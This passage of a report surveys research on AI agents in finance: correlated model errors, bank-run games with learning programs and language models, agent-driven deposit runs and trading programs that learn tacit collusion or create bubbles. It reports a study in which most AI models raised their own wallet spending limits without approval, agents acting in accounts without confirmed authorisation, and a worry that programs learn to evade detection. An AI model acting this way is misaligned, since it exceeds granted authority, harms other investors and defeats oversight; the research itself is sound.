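In Hansen and Lee's experiment, a computer drew each trader's signal separately, so the information itself could not produce a shared error, whereas Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same misleading comments. An agent that faithfully follows its own information will do well in the first experiment and badly in the second.

Suppose 101 agents each follow a signal that is right 70% of the time, without observing the others. If the signals are independent, the majority is almost never wrong. If all the agents get their signal from the same news report, they are all wrong together 30% of the time. The agents are not herding in either case, and a researcher who only checked whether they followed their own signals could not tell the two cases apart.

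One of Hansen and Lee's tests produced this kind of failure. They made red the good signal and green the bad one, reversing the usual convention in American finance. A quarter of all decisions were then backwards, all of them from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which bought on bad news and sold on good every time. A market full of these agents would have moved in the wrong direction without any agent copying another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest of the four models tested, handled the new colours without trouble, so better models may avoid this error. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025.

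Trading records alone may not distinguish herding from correlated errors, since a hundred funds that sell within the same minute might have copied each other or acted on the same report. A supervisor looking for herding would need to know whether traders respond to each other. Testing for correlated errors would mean giving many firms' models the same information, ideally including some that is false, and comparing what they do.

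### Whether using different providers helps

An obvious remedy is for firms to buy their models from different companies. Ross and colleagues doubt that this would address the main cause, because they found no significant effect of sharing a provider. But their test was very unlikely to detect a modest effect, because they list two models from each of four companies, and any seven of these eight include only three pairs from the same company.

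Kim, Garg and colleagues, who studied hundreds of models, did find that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company. The increase was about 7 percentage points in the largest set of models and 2 in a smaller one. This is small compared with the overall rate of agreement, which Ross and colleagues cite as roughly 60%. Using different providers therefore probably helps, but much of the similarity seems to be common to the whole industry.

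Copies of a single model are probably the worst case. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 between the errors of agents that use the same model, and attributes it to the stage of training that adjusts models towards preferred answers. By the formula, ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Ten agents using different models would be equivalent to about 1.8 if their errors had the correlation of 0.5 implied by Ross and colleagues' figures. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks.

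Ross and colleagues also separate errors by where they come from, which helps to show when more providers would be useful. Suppose the variance of an agent's error is 100, of which 30 comes from its model family, 20 from news and market conditions that affect every agent, and 50 from the agent's own circumstances. In a large market, the agents' own errors cancel out. Dividing the agents equally among several providers reduces the part that comes from model families, provided the families' errors are independent. It does nothing about the news. The table gives the typical error of the average, first in ordinary conditions and then when a false report raises the news part from 20 to 100:

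| Providers | Ordinary conditions | False report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 10.3 |
| Very many | 4.5 | 10.0 |

Most of the benefit of using more providers comes from the first few, and there is little benefit when everyone has read the same false report. If model families also tend to make the same mistakes, as the studies above suggest, the benefit is smaller still. According to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that investors cannot diversify away the risk from shared foundation models at all. Robinhood's built-in agents use models from two companies. Customers' different instructions should make their trades more varied, but many of the agents may be checking the same news at the same time each morning.

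The table assumes that all models respond to a false report in the same way, but sometimes they don't. In Wang and Saxena's tests, a market with equal numbers of Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek models would have had about a third fewer sellers after the 2013 tweet, because Luna did not sell on an unconfirmed report. When prices fell without any news, Luna did nothing, Gemini often bought and DeepSeek sometimes sold. But after a fake company press release that had caused a real crash in 2000, all three sold everything in every case, so a mix of providers would have made no difference.

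Even when firms use a balanced mix of models, some models may place more of the orders than others. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with five agents from each of three small open models, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Agents could buy, sell or do nothing. When a company announced layoffs in plain factual language, Mistral agents placed 17.5% of the orders. Their share rose to 57.4% when the announcement also explained what the layoffs might mean. With that explanation added, total orders across 30 markets went from 54 more sales than purchases to 55 more purchases than sales.

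Changing the wording didn't always change the total much. Rewording an announcement about new financing greatly changed which models were trading, but it changed the balance of orders by only three because the models' responses offset one another. Li and Bandyopadhyay then tested six more events, keeping the facts the same and adding one favourable and one unfavourable comment. This shifted about a fifth of the active decisions from one model family to another on average, and about a seventh when they repeated the test with different wording. A supervisor who counted only the installed models would have missed these shifts, because the installed models were split equally three ways every time. The models tested are much smaller than those that large firms would use, and the study didn't measure whether prices became less accurate.

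## Runs started or sped up by software agents

Many models can act together because they share the same error. But investors can also rush out of a fund, or customers out of a bank, even when nobody has made an error, because each person has more reason to leave as others leave. Economists call this kind of incentive strategic complementarity.

### A fund that can survive or collapse

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, tested AI investors in a simple game of this kind. Fifty investors each own a £1 share in a fund. Thirty of them can take their money out today, and the other 20 always stay. An investor who redeems, or takes the money out, gets £1. The fund's assets are hard to sell quickly, so it has to sell £1.25 of them to raise each £1. The remaining assets then earn a return, which the investors who stayed share equally. If W investors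 redeem, each one who stays gets:

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how good the fund's investments are. If nobody redeems, each investor ends up with 2θ, so the investments are worth keeping when θ is above 0.5. Each redemption takes out one investor but £1.25 of assets, which leaves less for everyone else. The table gives the payoff from staying, compared with £1 from redeeming:

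| Other investors who redeem | Weak fund (θ = 0.45) | Middling fund (θ = 0.6) | Strong fund (θ = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0.90 | £1.20 | £1.70 |
| 10 | £0.84 | £1.13 | £1.59 |
| 20 | £0.75 | £1.00 | £1.42 |
| 29 | £0.59 | £0.79 | £1.11 |

Whatever the others do, an investor does better by leaving the weak fund and staying in the strong one. In the middling fund, "everyone stays" and "everyone leaves" are both stable. An investor who leaves when the others all stay gets £1 instead of £1.20, and one who stays when the others all leave gets 79p instead of £1. All 30 would be better off if everyone stayed, but each does better by leaving if more than 20 others leave. With these numbers, both outcomes are stable whenever θ is between 0.5 and about 0.76.

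### How private information selects one outcome

The payoffs alone don't determine the outcome in the middling fund, but the outcome becomes clearer if investors know slightly less. Suppose each investor has only a private estimate of θ, which can be wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction.

An investor whose estimate is below 0.5 expects to lose by staying and redeems. One whose estimate is 0.51 thinks the fund is barely worth keeping, but knows that about 40% of the others probably have estimates below 0.5 and will redeem. Their redemptions would make staying worth less than £1, so this investor redeems too. An investor with an estimate of 0.52 must then allow for those at 0.51 leaving, and so on upwards. The same reasoning works downwards from investors whose estimates are so high that they will stay whatever the others do. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single estimate, below which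 everyone redeems and above which everyone stays.

An investor at the meeting point can't tell whether the other estimates are mostly higher or mostly lower, so every number of redemptions by the others, from 0 to 29, is equally likely. On average across those 30 cases, redemptions reduce the payoff from staying to 87.4% of 2θ, which equals £1 when θ is about 0.57. If θ is between 0.5 and 0.57, most investors leave a fund that would have paid each of them more than £1 if all had stayed.

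Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner extended this reasoning to banks in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (2005). Banks are a harder case because they pay customers in the order they arrive. Once a bank is running out of cash, someone who joins the queue may get nothing, so the advantage of withdrawing doesn't keep growing as more people withdraw. Goldstein and Pauzner proved that there is still a single threshold under certain conditions. They also found that promising more to people who withdraw early makes runs more likely.

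### Learning programs and language models in the same fund

In some tests, Anand and colleagues replaced the 30 active investors with Q-learning programs, which were not given the rules and learned from their own payoffs over 500,000 rounds. In others, they used 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model released in 2025. Each copy received the rules and the payoff formula in a prompt and made one decision.

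Some tests added the risk that the fund would default. In these tests, the investments returned twice their value with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average return was still 2θ, so investors who care only about the average should have behaved as before.

| Version of the game | Q-learning programs | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees θ, no default | All redeem below about 0.56 and all stay above it | All redeem below 0.5, none above about 0.76, and they split in between |
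| Everyone sees θ, fund can default | Redeem until θ reaches about 0.85 | Almost the same as without default |
| Private estimates, no default | Close to the predicted threshold if estimates are precise, but redeem too often if they are not | Close to the predicted threshold |

When the fund could default, the Q-learning programs ran from it even though it was sound and they would have earned more by staying, whatever the others did. If θ is 0.8, for example, staying pays an average of £1.60 when everyone stays, and £1.05 even when the other 29 leave.

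### The hot stove effect

The programs left because of how they learned from losses. Each program kept a running estimate of what staying paid and moved it a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. Suppose θ is 0.8 and the estimate has settled at the true average of £1.60. A default pays nothing, so one default lowers the estimate to £1.44, and five in a row lower it to 94p, less than the certain £1 from redeeming. Five in a row happens only about once in 3,000 tries, but the programs played long enough to meet such streaks.

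A program that comes to underrate staying redeems, and then gets no more data on what staying would have paid. It can correct the mistake only through random experiments, which became rarer as training went on. If a program overrates staying, it stays, and later defaults correct the mistake. Psychologists and economists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. Each program that leaves also reduces the payoff for those that stay, which makes them more likely to leave too.

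The strength of the effect depends on the settings. When θ was 0.8, programs at every learning speed Anand and colleagues tried learned to stay at first. The faster learners then drifted back to redeeming, while the slowest were still staying when training ended. If a default paid back 75p per £1 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the level of θ at which programs switched to staying fell by about 0.2. Letting the fund run out of cash raised that level to about 0.95.

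A program would come much closer to the true average if it kept experimenting and gave less weight to each new result as it gained experience. Anand and colleagues consider endless experimenting unrealistic because it costs money. That is fair for a program that learns by trading, but a firm can let its program experiment cheaply in a simulation. The result is therefore a warning about one common way of training programs rather than about reinforcement learning in general.

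### Why the language models split

The language models didn't learn to avoid risky funds through repeated losses. They calculated the average return and treated a risky fund like a safe one with the same average. Anand and colleagues used another language model to sort the copies' written reasoning, and found that nearly all the copies had correctly worked out how many redemptions would make leaving the better choice, such as 20 when θ is 0.6.

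The copies disagreed about what the others would do. When θ is 0.55, redeeming is better than staying if more than about 13 others redeem. Some copies expected the others to realise that everyone gains by staying, and stayed. A copy that gave each of the other 29 an even chance of redeeming expected 14 or 15 to do so, so it redeemed. The copies had identical prompts and no deliberate randomness, but tiny numerical differences between their computations started them on different lines of reasoning.

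A split of this kind is safer than a full run, but hard to plan for. If θ is 0.6, the investors who stay get about £1.11 each when 12 leave, but 96p when 22 leave. A fund manager who knew that all the investors used the same model still couldn't tell which outcome to prepare for.

Private estimates of θ removed most of the disagreement. In one test, θ was 0.55 and the estimates were wrong by up to 0.05. All 30 copies followed the same kind of rule, redeeming if their estimate fell below some threshold and assuming the others would do the same. Sixteen redeemed and 14 stayed because their estimates differed.

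This result may not carry over to real investors' agents. Each copy's prompt specified how large the errors could be and that every investor's error was independent. These details make the game resemble a well-known textbook problem, and some copies named the theory in their reasoning. An agent reading news about a real fund would have no such description, and Anand and colleagues did not test private estimates with a prompt in ordinary language.

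*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a short summary for the ECB's research bulletin, describes the Q-learning programs as unresponsive to private signals. That is roughly true if the fund can default and the signals are precise, because the programs then redeem at almost any value of θ. But the longer working paper shows that less precise signals did affect the programs: throughout training, some redeemed while others stayed. This mixture led to more redemptions than theory predicts when the fund could not default, and kept the programs from all redeeming together when it could.

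### What the game leaves out

Everyone in the game decides at the same moment, but investors in a real run can see others leaving and change their minds, so a split among language models might settle down or turn into a full run. The fund in the game also loses 25p for each £1 it raises, however much it sells. In a real market, larger sales push prices down further, so large redemptions would cost more per pound than small ones. But a real fund manager may be able to charge investors for leaving or suspend redemptions.

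Each test used only one type of investor, and all the language models were copies of one model that is now well over a year old. The experiment had no human players and compared the programs with economic theory, so it can't show whether either type would run more often than people do.

### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Banks are vulnerable to runs in the same way as the fund, because they lend out most of their customers' money and can't get it all back at once. People usually cite the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, to show how fast a modern run can be.

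Silicon Valley Bank had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and they lost value when rates rose. By the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to keep until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid, a loss almost as large as the roughly $16 billion of shareholders' money in the bank. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, it announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise new capital.

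According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, customers withdrew more than $40 billion on Thursday, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday. Together that was about 85% of its deposits. Regulators closed the bank on Friday morning. In 2008, customers of Washington Mutual, the largest American bank to fail, withdrew $19 billion over 16 days.

BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten* attributes much of the speed of the 2023 bank runs to phone banking and social media. The Fed's review also emphasised that many of Silicon Valley Bank's customers were start-ups backed by the same few venture capital investors, who told them to withdraw their money. About 94% of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit of $250,000 per customer, so most of the money was at risk if the bank failed. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (2024), Marco Cipriani, Thomas Eisenbach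 and Anna Kovner used records of payments between banks to identify 22 banks that suffered runs in March 2023. They found that a small number of large depositors drove these runs, rather than ordinary savers.

### Barr's argument about customers' agents

Barr (2026), in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, argued that AI agents could make runs even faster. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who had led the review of Silicon Valley Bank, gave the speech in Milan on 16 November. The Spanish-language news site Infobae reports the argument in most detail. Until now, customers have had to order each transfer themselves. An agent could notice that another bank pays more, or that the customer's own bank seems to be in trouble, and move the money immediately. If many customers used similar agents, a run could unfold within minutes, before the bank could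 raise cash or regulators could step in.

The speed of withdrawals matters even if the total is the same. Suppose a bank has £10 billion in cash and can raise another £3 billion an hour by borrowing against its bonds. If customers withdraw £30 billion over two eight-hour days, it can pay them all, because it can raise up to £48 billion in that time. If they withdraw £30 billion in one hour, it has only £13 billion to pay them with. Silicon Valley Bank had a similar problem on the Thursday night, when it still owned tens of billions of dollars of bonds but couldn't pledge enough of them to the Fed in time to borrow what it needed.

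Barr was describing a possibility, and said he was speaking only for himself. But EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that he said large banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts, and had no way to confirm that the customers had authorised them. He did not name the banks or say how many cases there were.

Others doubt that such runs are close. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) points to technical obstacles and to depositors' habit of leaving their money where it is. Meta's Muse, the best-known consumer agent, launched in September 2026 and can read customers' bank balances through the data company Plaid. But according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits*, Plaid's announcement doesn't describe Muse moving money between banks. Some smaller services already move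 money automatically. Rivo, a San Francisco start-up, puts customers' idle cash into short-term government debt and brings it back in time to pay their bills.

### Looking for better interest rates

The two triggers in Barr's argument, yield gaps and signs of weakness, work differently. American current accounts pay an average of about 0.1% interest, while some other accounts pay 3.3% to 5%. When an agent moves money to earn more, the gain doesn't depend on what other customers do, so the agent isn't joining a run in the sense of the fund game. The bank can respond by raising its own rate.

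The cost to banks could still be large. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI could soon get you more interest on your money* cites a Reuters analysis of more than 500 American banks. It found that if $3.8 trillion of savings moved to accounts paying 4%, the banks would pay an extra $79 billion a year in interest, which would wipe out the profits of 32 of them. Reuters assumed that all this money would move, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Citi's analysts expect any shift to be gradual, according to PYMNTS.

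Agents searching for better rates could cause a run in two ways. Over several years, higher interest costs could weaken a bank until its customers have a real reason to leave. A sudden outflow could cause a run sooner, because other customers' agents might misread it as a sign of fear. If a rival bank raised its rate and thousands of agents moved their owners' savings there the same morning, an agent monitoring the first bank for signs of trouble would detect only that deposits were falling.

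### Weak banks and sound banks

A run on a weak bank is like the redemptions from a fund with θ below 0.5. The bank has already lost the money, and the run determines when it fails and which customers bear the loss. Faster agents could be useful in this case. Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses were in its published accounts for months before the run, and agents that read those accounts might have moved some deposits in 2022, when the bank had more time to raise capital. But faster agents would also leave officials less time to arrange an orderly closure, which officials prefer to do over a weekend.

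A run on a sound bank does more damage than a run on an insolvent one, because it destroys value that would have survived if customers had stayed. Agents could start such a run after a false report like the Associated Press tweet of 2013, or after mistaking a technical outage for a shortage of cash. Even with accurate information, they could start one if each expected the others to withdraw their money. A sound bank can usually survive a run by borrowing against its assets if it has time.

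During a run, it is hard to tell whether the bank is unsound or its depositors are wrong to fear that it is. Its soundness depends on the value of loans that it rarely sells, and selling them in a hurry lowers their price. A fast run is also dangerous because it gives supervisors and other lenders less time to check whether the fear is justified.

### Deposit insurance

If an insurer guarantees that investors who stay will get at least £1, leaving is never the better choice, however many others redeem. An agent that accounts for insurance therefore has little reason to move an insured balance to protect it from a run. Realtid's *AI kan ge bankkunden makt över sparräntan* argues that an agent must weigh deposit guarantees and withdrawal terms as well as the interest rate, or it may make choices that its owner would have rejected.

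Agents that manage companies' cash are more likely to start a fear-driven run than agents for ordinary consumers, because most households hold less than the American insurance limit of $250,000 in any one bank. Companies held most of the money that left Silicon Valley Bank. But these agents could also make deposits safer. A company with $2 million in one American bank has $1.75 million uninsured. Its agent could divide the money equally among eight banks, which would insure all of it and remove most of the reason to run.

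Deposit insurance does not stop customers from leaving for a better rate, and even insured customers may briefly lose access to their money when a bank fails. Avoiding a two-day delay may not be worth an hour of a person's time, but it is worth a transfer that an agent can make in seconds.

### Transfer limits and restrictions on agents

A limit on transfers slows a run. Suppose a bank has a million customers with £20,000 each. If their agents can move everything at once, £20 billion could leave in minutes. With a limit of £2,000 a day per customer, at most £2 billion could leave on the first day. But a limit also gives agents a reason to start earlier. An agent that needs ten days to empty an account might begin at the first rumour instead of waiting for firm evidence of trouble. Limits low enough to stop a run could also prevent customers from buying a house or paying wages.

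The bank would have to enforce the limit itself, because a limit inside the agent may not hold. BTC-ECHO describes a study by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine out of ten AI models raised their own spending limits on digital wallets without human approval. According to Infobae, Barr called for strict proof of an agent's identity, the customer's explicit consent to each action and technical limits on what agents can do.

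If agents needed customers' consent for each transfer, withdrawals would again have to wait for people to react. This would probably prevent a run that finishes in minutes, especially at night. It might not prevent one as fast as Silicon Valley Bank's, because agents could send a million customers the same warning at the same moment, with a button to approve the transfer.

Some American banks are limiting agents' access (International Business Times, *Banks are closing the door to AI agents*, 2026). This may well reduce the risk of a sudden run, but banks also have a commercial reason to do it, since it protects deposits on which they pay almost no interest. Customers could still log in and move their money themselves, as they did in 2023. A bank that shut agents out during a scare might also convince customers that it was unable to pay.

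## Trading programs that learn to collude or manipulate

In the fund game, Q-learning programs harmed themselves by learning to leave a sound fund. Programs trained the same way can also learn, without being told to, habits that raise their own profits and make prices less accurate for everyone else. This can happen because they are rewarded only for profit, which depends partly on how far their own orders move the price.

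Suppose two funds both discover that a share trading at £100 is really worth £112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by £1, and for simplicity they pay the final price for all their shares. Each fund can buy 3,000 or 4,000. One fund's profit is then:

| | Rival buys 3,000 | Rival buys 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund buys 3,000 | £18,000 | £15,000 |
| Fund buys 4,000 | £20,000 | £16,000 |

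Each of the two funds earns more by buying 4,000 shares than 3,000, whatever the other does. If they trade against each other only once, both buy 4,000, the price rises to £108 and each makes £16,000. If both bought 3,000, each would make £18,000, but the price would rise only to £106, further below the share's true value.

### Tacit collusion

Two funds that meet repeatedly can both keep to 3,000 if each expects the other to respond to heavier buying. A fund that buys 4,000 once gains £2,000. If both funds then buy 4,000 for the next two rounds, it makes £2,000 less in each round than if both had kept to 3,000, leaving it £2,000 worse off overall.

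Economists call this tacit collusion, in which competitors keep their profits above the competitive level by competing less aggressively, without agreeing to do so. In an ordinary cartel, the funds' managers would agree on 3,000 shares by phone. Tacit collusion also differs from correlated error, in which funds misjudge what the share is worth and usually lose money. Colluding funds can know that it is worth £112, and they gain by not trading fully on that knowledge.

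Most research on whether programs can learn to collude concerns the prices of ordinary products. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, became the model for later studies. The researchers let Q-learning programs set prices for competing products, and the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers made one program cut its price, its rival did the same, and then both gradually raised their prices again. These programs could see each other's prices exactly, whereas a trader in a financial market usually sees only the market price, which also moves with everyone else's orders.

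### A simulated market with informed traders

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether Q-learning programs would collude under these harder conditions. In each round, traders buy and sell a new asset that expires at the end of the round. In the main tests, two programs are given the asset's exact payoff. They trade alongside noise traders, who place random orders, and investors who ignore news, buying when the price is below its usual level and selling when it is above. A market maker, who sees only the total of the programs' and noise traders' orders, sets the price and tries to avoid both large holdings and inaccurate prices.

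Each program is given the last round's price and asset value and the current asset value, but not its rival's orders. It then chooses one of 15 order sizes. It learns a separate value for each order size in each possible situation, 46,500 in all, and experiments less over time. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and stopped a run only when no program had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

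The programs ended up earning more than competitive profits across a wide range of conditions. In one market with little random trading, their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, which was about three quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. In the two-fund example, a perfect cartel raises profits by only 12.5%.

### Punishing a rival through the price

When there is little random trading, a program can infer a lot about a rival's trades from the price. In the two-fund example, a price of £107 instead of £106 would show that somebody had bought an extra 1,000 shares. The programs learned to place small orders if the last price had moved only moderately with the asset's value, and large ones if it had moved a lot. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, because a price beyond some threshold triggers a period of heavy trading that punishes everyone.

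The programs reached this strategy without reasoning about each other. Early on, when they were all experimenting at random, large orders earned the most. As the experiments became rarer, the programs all placed large orders, competed away much of their profit and lowered their estimates of what such orders were worth. Occasional experiments then showed that small orders earned more after a moderate price move. Small orders also kept the next price move moderate, so the programs kept placing them. After a big price move, large orders were still the best choice because rivals were placing them too.

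Dou and colleagues tested whether the programs were using the price to keep each other in line by disturbing it with an unexpected order. An order about 0.25% as large as a program's usual one had no effect on what the programs did next. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made the programs trade more heavily in the next round, by similar amounts, and the effect had faded considerably by the round after that. When the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared. This is good evidence that the programs were using the price in this way.

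### A shared bias towards timid trading

When there is a lot of random trading, a fund can infer almost nothing about its rival from a price of £107. The programs still earned more than competitive profits, because of a learning bias much like the hot stove effect. Suppose random buying raises the price by £10 just as a fund is buying. That costs the fund £40,000 if it buys 4,000 shares and £30,000 if it buys 3,000. Large orders therefore produce the worst losses, and after a few such losses a program rarely tries large orders again.

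Both programs therefore settle on small orders. Each is making a mistake, because it could earn more by trading heavily while its rival held back. But since both make the same mistake, both profit at other investors' expense. Their correlated error is about how to trade rather than what the asset is worth.

To confirm that punishment played no part, Dou and colleagues forced one program to place a larger order for a single round. That program made more money and its rival made less, but the rival didn't respond, and the first program went back to small orders. This might not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' terminology. Dou and colleagues include it because the programs earn more than they would under competition, and each could gain in the short run, at the other's expense, by trading more heavily.

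### When each kind arises and who pays

Which kind of collusion emerged depended on how much the price revealed about the programs' trades:

| Random trading | Investors who ignore news | What kept orders small |
|---|---|---|
| Little | Many | Punishment through the price |
| A lot | Many | Learning bias |
| Little or a lot | Few | Learning bias |

The last row is the least obvious. When few investors ignore news, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders it receives. Informed traders then have to trade in small amounts to avoid revealing what they know, so the price mostly reflects random orders and is useless for detecting a rival's trades.

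When many investors ignored news, the programs' extra profits were largest when random trading was low or high, and smaller in between. As random trading increases, it first makes punishment harder and then strengthens the learning bias. Increasing the number of informed programs from two to nine generally weakened both kinds of collusion.

Regardless of the mechanism, more collusion meant lower liquidity, less informative prices and larger gaps between price and value. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored news, those investors lost about 108 units a round and the two programs gained about 54 each. When there was a lot of random trading, the programs gained the same amount, but the random traders, known as noise traders, bore about 20 units of the loss.

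Although none of this is a crash, it is a danger to stability because a fund facing a margin call would have to sell in a less liquid market. It is hard to say how much further the price would fall, because Dou and colleagues measure liquidity by how little random orders change the market maker's holdings, not by price impact.

### Market makers that charge too much

Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, gave Q-learning programs the market maker's job instead. The programs learned to protect themselves against clients with better information, but they also charged a markup over the competitive price. In the earlier example, a market maker broke even by quoting 1p either side of its estimate. Competition should push it close to that figure, but a program with a markup might settle at 2p.

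The markup was larger when programs had noisier feedback on what their quotes earned on average. In an earlier version of the paper, Colliard and colleagues found that the markup shrank as the number of market makers grew. According to Dou and colleagues, these programs don't condition their quotes on past events, so they can't punish a rival that quotes a better price. Their high markups must therefore come from how they learn.

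The gap between the programs' buying and selling prices also changed more when the danger from informed clients rose than when it fell, a pattern that a supervisor could look for. Wide gaps on ordinary days could reduce the savings that automated market making has brought investors, though this is a different problem from the withdrawal of quotes in a crash.

### Programs that plan ahead

An early official warning about such behaviour came in Hall's May 2024 speech on neural networks in trading. He imagined a program called Flo that tries to predict what other traders will do rather than what assets are worth. Hall cited an early version of Dou and colleagues' results as evidence that such programs could collude. He also feared a worse outcome, in which Flo learns that it profits most when markets are unstable and so learns to amplify shocks. This tendency could stay hidden on normal days.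 Hall stressed that he was describing future risks, not anything he had seen in markets.

A second study by the same three economists comes closer to testing this fear. Dou (2026) summarises it in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, and Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) presents it to a wider audience. The study's trading programs have planning modules, which estimate how today's trades will change the market the programs face later. The programs trade with positive-feedback investors, who buy because prices have risen and sell because prices have fallen. Other traders can bet against wrong prices, but only to a limited extent.

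When there was a lot of positive-feedback trading, the planning programs learned to create and exploit bubbles. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes the usual sequence. After a real rise in the asset's value, the programs buy together and push the price too high. Trend-followers buy because the price has risen, the programs sell, and the price drops back to the true value. The reverse can happen after bad news. If good news raises a share's value from £100 to £102, but the price goes to £106 before returning to £102, the price has moved by £10 in total instead of £2.

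Creating a bubble together is harder to coordinate than holding back. Once the price is far too high, each program can profit by selling before the others. If one abandons the pattern early, no large bubble forms and the others can do little to punish it. The programs overcame both problems with a more complex price-trigger strategy, again without communicating.

Bubbles threaten stability more directly than timid trading does. Slides for the same talk, published by the ECB (2026), describe the programs' joint selling as a "crash-like reversal". If some trend-followers had borrowed to buy near the top, margin calls during the reversal could force them to sell, pushing the price below its true value. The number of trend-followers could also grow if more retail investors use agents that trade like those in Ouyang and Sui's simulated markets.

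In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Zheng (2026) gave a program a reward chosen to make it act like a manipulator, whereas the planning programs began with only a profit motive. The manipulator caused fewer episodes of market stress than herd-following or rational traders did, but its episodes lasted longest. A supervisor who only counted episodes might therefore overlook it.

### Whether real markets would behave this way

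The most obvious doubt is whether such programs could learn fast enough in real markets. Dou and colleagues' reactive programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round a second during normal American trading hours, 20 million rounds would take more than three years and 50 billion more than 8,000 years, and real markets change much faster than that.

Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets before using them. Their computers finished a full experiment in six hours or less. But the programs in those experiments learned alongside the rivals they would later face, while competing firms would normally train theirs separately. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn found that product-pricing programs that had learned to collude went back to competing when they faced unfamiliar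 rivals.

Language models may need less practice to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that agents setting product prices quickly came to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. This weakens the objection that collusion takes too long to learn, but setting product prices is simpler than trading on private information in a noisy market.

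New rivals could also break up collusion by trading more heavily. In an earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues suggested that firms might avoid better algorithms because their rivals would upgrade too, which would lower everyone's profits. That prospect might restrain a firm that already profits from the collusion, but a newcomer has no such profits to protect.

There is little field evidence from financial markets because, as Goldstein points out, researchers don't know which traders use which algorithms. The best-known evidence from elsewhere is a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose if both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not if only one had. Petrol stations post their prices publicly and face the same few rivals every day, which makes collusion easier.

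Goldstein argues that results from programs in simulated markets should carry over to real markets better than results from experiments on people, because people may act differently when they know they are in an experiment. The simulated market still has to resemble a real one. The earlier version of the collusion paper describes itself as a qualitative proof of concept, which seems a fair description of the evidence so far.

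### Laws about agreement and intent

American competition law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but competitors do not break it merely by behaving alike. In 1994, William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Investigators later obtained recorded phone calls in which dealers pressed others to keep their quotes wide. If two firms had instead told their programs to maximise profit, investigators would have no such calls to find, and perhaps no line of code that mentioned the other firm.

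Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. This is partly a dispute about the word "collusion", which Dou and colleagues define by behaviour and profits. Brown is right that caution isn't suspicious in itself, since any large trader tries not to move the price against itself. But the competitive benchmark already allows for this. The two funds in the example stop at 4,000 shares even when they compete, because buying more would raise the price too far. When they collude, each fund cuts its purchase further, to 3,000 shares, which raises its profit only if its rival does the same.

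Laws against market manipulation face a similar problem when they depend on intent. American law defines spoofing by the trader's intention to cancel an order, and Sarao admitted that intention when he pleaded guilty. A planning program may inflate a price using only genuine orders, without anyone at its firm wanting a bubble. British and European rules rely more on effects, such as whether orders are likely to give a misleading signal about the price. These rules might cover the bubbles, but they are less suited to timid trading, because a small genuine order isn't obviously misleading.

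Judging collusion by its effects would be difficult too. A court would have to establish, for example, that the price should have been £108 instead of £106, but nobody can observe what the competitive price would have been. The court would also struggle to impose a remedy, since it could hardly order a fund to buy more shares.

The case might be easier to prove if the firms bought their software from the same supplier. Dou and colleagues compare this to a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a company that serves them all. Investigators could then examine the supplier's software and contracts, but the firms might have chosen the same product simply because it was good.

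Hall proposed holding the managers who deploy a program responsible for what it does, even if it behaves differently from the simplified explanation they were given. He also suggested training programs on the market's rules, but warned that a program might learn to avoid getting caught instead of obeying them. Restricting a program's memory may stop it from punishing rivals, but Dou and colleagues warn that this could strengthen the learning bias that also leads to timid trading.

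## Predictions that change what they predict

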